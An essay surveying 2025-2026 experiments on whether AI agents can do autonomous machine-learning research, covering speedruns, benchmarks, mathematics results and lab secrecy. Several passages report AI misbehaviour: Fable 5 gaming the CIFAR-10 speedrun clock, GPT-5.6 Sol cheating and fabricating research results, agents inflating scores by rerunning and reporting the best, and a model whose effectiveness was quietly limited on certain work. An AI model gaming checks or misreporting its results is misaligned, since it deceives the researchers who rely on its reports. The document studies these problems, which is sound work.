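The nanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as quickly as possible on one machine with eight GPUs. Between June 2024 and August 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three minutes. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) chose the speedrun as a test for AI because improvements found there often help language models in general.

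The system kept a library of training programs. In each round it showed OpenAI's o3 some of the best programs with their timings, asked for changes, ran the altered programs and stored the results. After about 900 programs, the fastest finished in 172.68 seconds, 1.4% quicker than the human record of 175.2. The gain was about as large as the human improvements just before it, and came from storing the model's largest matrices as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, while leaving the more sensitive parameters in their original format. Other models proposed bolder designs, though none of these set the record. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, suggested estimating how hard each token was and spending more computation on the hard ones.

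A much larger test followed in August 2026. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from Prime Intellect, a company that works on open AI models, covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the competition that counts training steps instead of seconds. Each agent started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. The agent had eight GPUs and no internet access, and it knew that a better recipe existed. To claim an improvement, it had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random starting points and reach an average loss slightly better than the target, which left about a one in a thousand chance of passing by luck.

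The table gives the share of the 690-step gap that some of the models closed. The Kimi models come from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Length of best run | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.7 days | 41% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 days | 36% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.6 days | 24% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0 days | 16% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 days | 19% | 36% |
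| GPT-5.5 | 1.1 days | 8% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 1.6 days | 7% | 7% |

Much of Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 comes from its longer run. After one day they were 35 steps apart, less than the roughly 54 steps by which two runs of the same model typically differ at that point. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days, or about an eighth as many per day. The figures somewhat overstate every model's performance, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs and continued only the most promising.

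Prime Intellect concluded that none of the runs had produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the agents found the same winning ideas, which resemble ones already in the literature. The models differed in how carefully they experimented. Weaker ones dropped an idea after a single bad result, or blamed it for failures caused by their own mistakes. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful change because of bugs it had introduced. Sutskever described this mistake when explaining why researchers need a belief that something has to work. Stronger models retested borderline results and returned to old failures when the recipe changed. Fable 5 eventually began testing pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

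This is a real form of research taste, but the agents used it only to improve a recipe with a fixed goal. Prime Intellect is not sure that methods from such a competition would carry over to large models, and it could not tell whether the lack of novelty came from the models or from the competition. It noticed that agents became slightly more creative when they could not search for papers, which is slight evidence that agents trained on the existing literature will favor established ideas.

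The 82% also depends on the starting point and the time allowed. In another test that Prime Intellect mentions, the company Intology gave agents about 2.7 days on similar hardware, and they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

### A borrowed idea and a stopped clock

In a second competition, contestants race to train a network on a single GPU to classify 94% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset correctly. The human record was 2.59 seconds until an AI system built by the company Hiverge cut the time to about 1.98. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026), Fulcrum gave three models five attempts each to beat Hiverge's time, with 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed, but Fable 5 reached 1.828 seconds, a 7.6% reduction.

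Fable 5 first trained on images shrunk from 32 pixels on a side to 24, then moved to 28 and finally to full size. An image 24 pixels wide has only 56% as many pixels as a full one, so the early steps need much less computation, which more than makes up for the slightly longer training the method requires. The technique is standard in competitions with larger images, but no solution in the public record of this one had used it. Fable 5 found it in four of its five runs. Opus 4.8 had the same idea but wrongly remembered that an existing solution already used it, and never tried it.

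People make many useful discoveries by carrying a technique from one field to another, so this deserves some credit as research. It should also be the easiest kind of discovery for a model trained on text from many fields.

Fable 5's improvement first appeared to be 22%, but Fable 5 had moved some of the work to before the clock started, submitted copies of the same program in the hope of landing on a faster machine, and let the chip cool for 60 seconds before each timed run. Fulcrum removed these tricks and reran the program 200 times to find the real gain. The tricks often began after Fable 5 had declared its work complete and the software told it to continue. Fulcrum concluded that people would have to work hard to design goals for larger projects that agents could not exploit this way.

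### The public record has not sped up

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for a change of pace around January 2026 in seven long-running series of improvements to algorithms and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The series are the two speedruns, the chess program Stockfish, file compression, two measures of progress on a family of planning problems, and the number of operations theoretically needed to multiply matrices. Only the speedruns contain records credited to AI.

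Five AI contributions to nanoGPT account for a fairly small share of the roughly 700-fold reduction in its training time since 2019. METR found little progress on nanoGPT from January to August 2025 and steady progress after that, and it thinks contestants may have used AI without saying so. The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the single change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster.

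The lack of acceleration across the seven series is weaker evidence than it appears. The compression record has not changed since 2023, so it could not have shown much either way, and one of the planning series is updated only once a year, most recently in 2025. AI agents also collected and analysed the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain despite its audit.

METR still found the result puzzling. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported advances on all five optimization problems they tried, using a simple model and very little compute. Meanwhile, the discovery of security flaws had sped up sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which is encryption software, disclosed 6 in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. A program can check a faster algorithm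 about as easily as a security flaw, so ease of checking cannot be the whole explanation.

METR's other possible explanations lead to different forecasts. One is that companies have spent heavily on finding flaws, with Anthropic alone promising up to $100 million in model use. If that is the reason, a laboratory that spent as much on training methods might see a similar jump. Optimization may instead be harder for today's models, or its easy improvements may already have been found, in which case more spending would bring smaller gains. Laboratories may also be keeping their improvements secret. In any case, the seven series measure progress towards goals that people set long ago, so even a sharp acceleration in them would mostly be evidence about efficiency gains that delay the limits of reinforcement learning.

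### Inventing a method

The clearest case of a machine finding a general training method comes from reinforcement learning. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked with agents that learn to play video games. A researcher normally writes the rule that updates an agent's behaviour and predictions after each experience. Oh and colleagues had a neural network supply the rule instead, and adjusted that network so that a large population of agents learned better in many different games. The resulting rule beat every existing one on a standard set of Atari games, and several leading algorithms on tests not used in the search.

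That method is better than those people had written, and it worked outside the setting where it was found. But people chose the problem, the form the rule could take and the measure of success. The search also required training many agents from start to finish, which is practical for games but would take an extremely large amount of compute for language models. If the search did work for language models, it would produce more efficient RL.

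*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can invent methods across machine learning. It has 140 tasks in 12 areas, from pretraining to robotics. In each task, an agent sees the full code of at least three strong human methods and may change only one component, such as the rule for updating parameters. It cannot gain by making the model bigger. On each measure, the worst of the human methods scores 0 and the best scores 50. The benchmark combines scores from at least three settings with a geometric mean, so failing in one setting lowers the result more than it would with an ordinary average. For example, scores of 50, 50 and 10 give 29 instead of 37.

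The best human methods average 42.6, because no single method wins on every measure. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0, up from 28.1 on its first attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 34.9 and GPT-5.4 reached 27.8. The agents had the human code, so resubmitting the best human method unchanged would have scored about 42.6, higher than the average for any agent's new methods. Opus 4.6 did, however, beat the human methods in optimization and theory, by 50.1 to 41.3, and in robotics.

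Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods and presented the result as new. Truly new components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why they should work. When Lyu and colleagues asked the agents for careful tuning instead of invention, the weaker models did better than before, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about the same.

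Another experiment bears on whether automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Before submitting a pretraining method, agents could run small experiments and extrapolate from the results. They could divide the compute of two full-sized training runs among up to 20 tests on models with 51 million to 345 million parameters. Scores generally fell. Only GPT-5.4's score improved, and it used little of its compute budget.

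In the other, Lyu and colleagues let systems search for longer. More attempts helped on simple tasks up to a point, but on a hard task the systems never reached the best human score. Evolutionary search and a version of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' technique maintained or improved performance in the settings the system could see, but performance in a hidden setting declined. We would expect this from Lambert's argument about narrow scores.

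These models were from early 2026. They had at most three tests per task in the main experiment and about five GPU-hours for a typical task. Later models and larger budgets could produce much better results. A project called OpenRSI has previewed tasks that use up to about 20,000 GPU-hours per run.

### Research without a score to climb

Epoch AI's InnovationEval experiment gave agents a target but no method for reaching it, and the best attempt achieved 15% of a human method's gain. Even when Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the human paper, it did not match the published result. This weakens the case that agents could quickly sort through the proposals laboratories already have.

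Anthropic's own restrictions on Fable 5 may have contributed to its failure in InnovationEval. According to METR, the model's system card says Anthropic limits its effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, or AI chips. Anthropic at first applied these limits without telling users, and later made them explicit. The limits may not have applied to InnovationEval, which asked for a method to use after pretraining, because that is not among the examples. They do not seem to have been the main reason for the failure, since Fable 5 had the best result in Prime Intellect's competition, which is about pretraining, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Anthropic does not control, also fell far short in InnovationEval.

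The most open-ended test so far gave AI agents no score to optimize. Peter Kirgis and colleagues, a group based at Princeton, had agents try to answer the main research questions of two unpublished papers, which the papers' authors had written down for the test. They call this a shadow evaluation, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) summarizes the results. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, web access, GPU credits and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

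The agents read the literature, set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote the papers without help. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly rejected those directions on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their own AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their budgets, and one stopped seven hours early.

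Dropping a good idea because its first test looks bad is the kind of mistake that would make a search miss the next paradigm. But two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

Three models each took part in three of the four tests in the table, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | nanoGPT: share of the gap to the human record | CIFAR-10: gain on the record | InnovationEval: share of the human method's gain | Shadow evaluation |
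|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 82% | 7.6% | none | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | not tested | 15% | one extra run as a check |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | none | not tested | both papers rejected |

The columns use different units, so 82% and 15% can't be compared directly. But Fable 5 did more than twice as well as Sol on nanoGPT and worse than Sol in InnovationEval, so a model's skill at improving a score is a poor guide to how it will do when it has to invent the thing to be scored. None of these experiments asked for a discovery as large as reasoning RL. An agent that failed them might conceivably make one by chance, but that seems unlikely.

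### What false results would cost

Both models in InnovationEval recognized that their repeated runs would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable 5 called this fishing in its notes. OpenAI admits in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). The cheating also kept METR from measuring the model reliably. METR estimated that the length of task Sol could complete half the time was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Test designers now expect this behaviour. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents have ten hours on one GPU to improve a small model, an AI judge looks for cheating, and any run it flags receives the score of the unimproved model.

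Reporting only the best of many runs would slow a laboratory's search for a successor to reinforcement learning. Suppose it tests 50 ideas, of which one works, and a useless idea has a 5% chance of looking good in a single test. Testing each idea once would leave two or three false successes alongside the real one. If agents rerun every idea 20 times and report the best result, a useless idea has a 64% chance of looking good, and the laboratory has about 31 false successes. It would then need a larger test to settle each one, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips can run few large tests.

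The remedy is fairly simple in principle. Prime Intellect required agents to prove each record with eight runs they could not alter. It also ran automated checks for cheating, and stopped after hundreds of them found none. This worked because one short program could test whether a recipe was better, but nobody has an equivalent program for testing whether a new paradigm is promising.

### Original ideas in mathematics

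Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI systems can produce ideas no person has had. In April 2025, Dwarkesh Patel noted that models had memorized nearly every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made a single discovery. By August 2026, METR had counted three problems from famous published lists that AI had helped solve that year. Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled one of 100 open problems collected by the mathematician Ben Green, and OpenAI's Astra answered half of another.

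The Jacobian result is the easiest to trust. According to the conjecture, if a certain determinant calculated from a polynomial map's derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first. A counterexample is a specific list of polynomials and two different points that the map sends to the same place. Anyone with standard algebra software can calculate the determinant and check the two points, without trusting the model or following its reasoning.

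Longer proofs need more careful checking. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that the results OpenAI released in October 2026 included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, with an average of three hours of computing per question. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Many of the 722 papers do have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For those, mathematicians mainly have to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. OpenAI also says its AI has resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That would be the most impressive result if it holds up, and it deserves the most scrutiny.

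These results weaken Yuan Cao's view that language models can only recombine what they have learned. If a counterexample to an old conjecture counts as recombination, so does much of human mathematics, and the distinction is no longer useful for forecasting. People were also less involved than one might expect. METR quotes Anthropic's account of a result on the Riemann hypothesis, which began when an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the problem and left the mathematical choices to it. METR adds that such accounts can hide the expertise that went into choosing problems, training the model and checking the answers.

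The results carry over less well to the search for a new paradigm. In mathematics somebody has already stated the question, and a failed attempt takes little time. If OpenAI's model attempted all 500 problems, it failed on 82% of them, spending about three hours on each. The laboratory that could run 100 large tests a month would need five months to try 500 training ideas once each. Ramez Naam makes a similar point about training in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* He expects AI to become superhuman in fields like formal mathematics, where a computer can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers almost perfectly, without becoming superhuman in general.

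A successor paradigm might still come partly through mathematics. Researchers could use a theorem about how networks learn to choose which designs to test, and they could check the theorem without chips. That hope is reasonable, but the results published so far are in pure mathematics.

### Discoveries that laboratories keep to themselves

Public experiments reveal little about what companies have found. The few internal discoveries that companies have announced are efficiency gains, but a company that found something larger would have good reason to keep it secret. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to rewrite and test programs, made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster. This cut total training time by 1%, so the operation must have taken up only about a twentieth of it. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a small model that predicts upcoming tokens,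 which raised the efficiency of generating text by more than 15%.

METR's investigation at Anthropic suggests that AI is speeding up work there more than outsiders can see. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated the pace had doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. But Anthropic removed from the public version the analysis of what might limit further acceleration, which matters most for judging how far the acceleration can go. In a separate note on measuring agents, METR (2026) points out that capability-based measures always lag, because a research advance affects them only once a model that uses it exists.

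OpenAI released o1-preview ten months after rumors of its breakthrough in reasoning RL spread. With a similar delay, a laboratory could have found a successor to reasoning RL early in 2026 without any public sign of it by the autumn. The lack of a publicly known successor is therefore good evidence that none was found in 2025, but weak evidence about the months since. Secrecy can't explain the results of InnovationEval or the shadow evaluations, however, because those tested the models directly.

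### How quickly the scores are rising

Prime Intellect's runs allow a fairer comparison between model generations if each model gets one day and both models in a pair use the same agent software. Kimi K3 scores slightly lower in this comparison than in the earlier table because its best run used different software from Kimi K2.7's.

| Older model | Newer model | Gap closed in one day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
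| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% to 19% | 2.3 times |
| Kimi K2.7 | Kimi K3 | 7% to 22% | 3.1 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | 16% to 36% | 2.2 times |

Scores doubled or tripled from one model to the next. Some of the gain may be memory, because the models' training data end at different dates and a newer model may have been trained on more papers describing the winning techniques. Scores also vary by about 8 percentage points between runs, which is as much as the older GPT and Kimi models scored in total. Agents have also improved outside this competition. OpenAI estimates that the share of its two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

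If the best InnovationEval score also doubled with each generation, it would rise from 15% of the human method's gain to 30%, 60% and then 120% in three generations. That might take only a year or two at the recent pace of releases. But this projection starts from one data point on one task, and there is no evidence that the score will follow the nanoGPT pattern. The human method also only improves training within the current paradigm, so matching it would still leave the larger step of moving beyond that paradigm.

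Newer models also fall short in ordinary work. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were the two highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.
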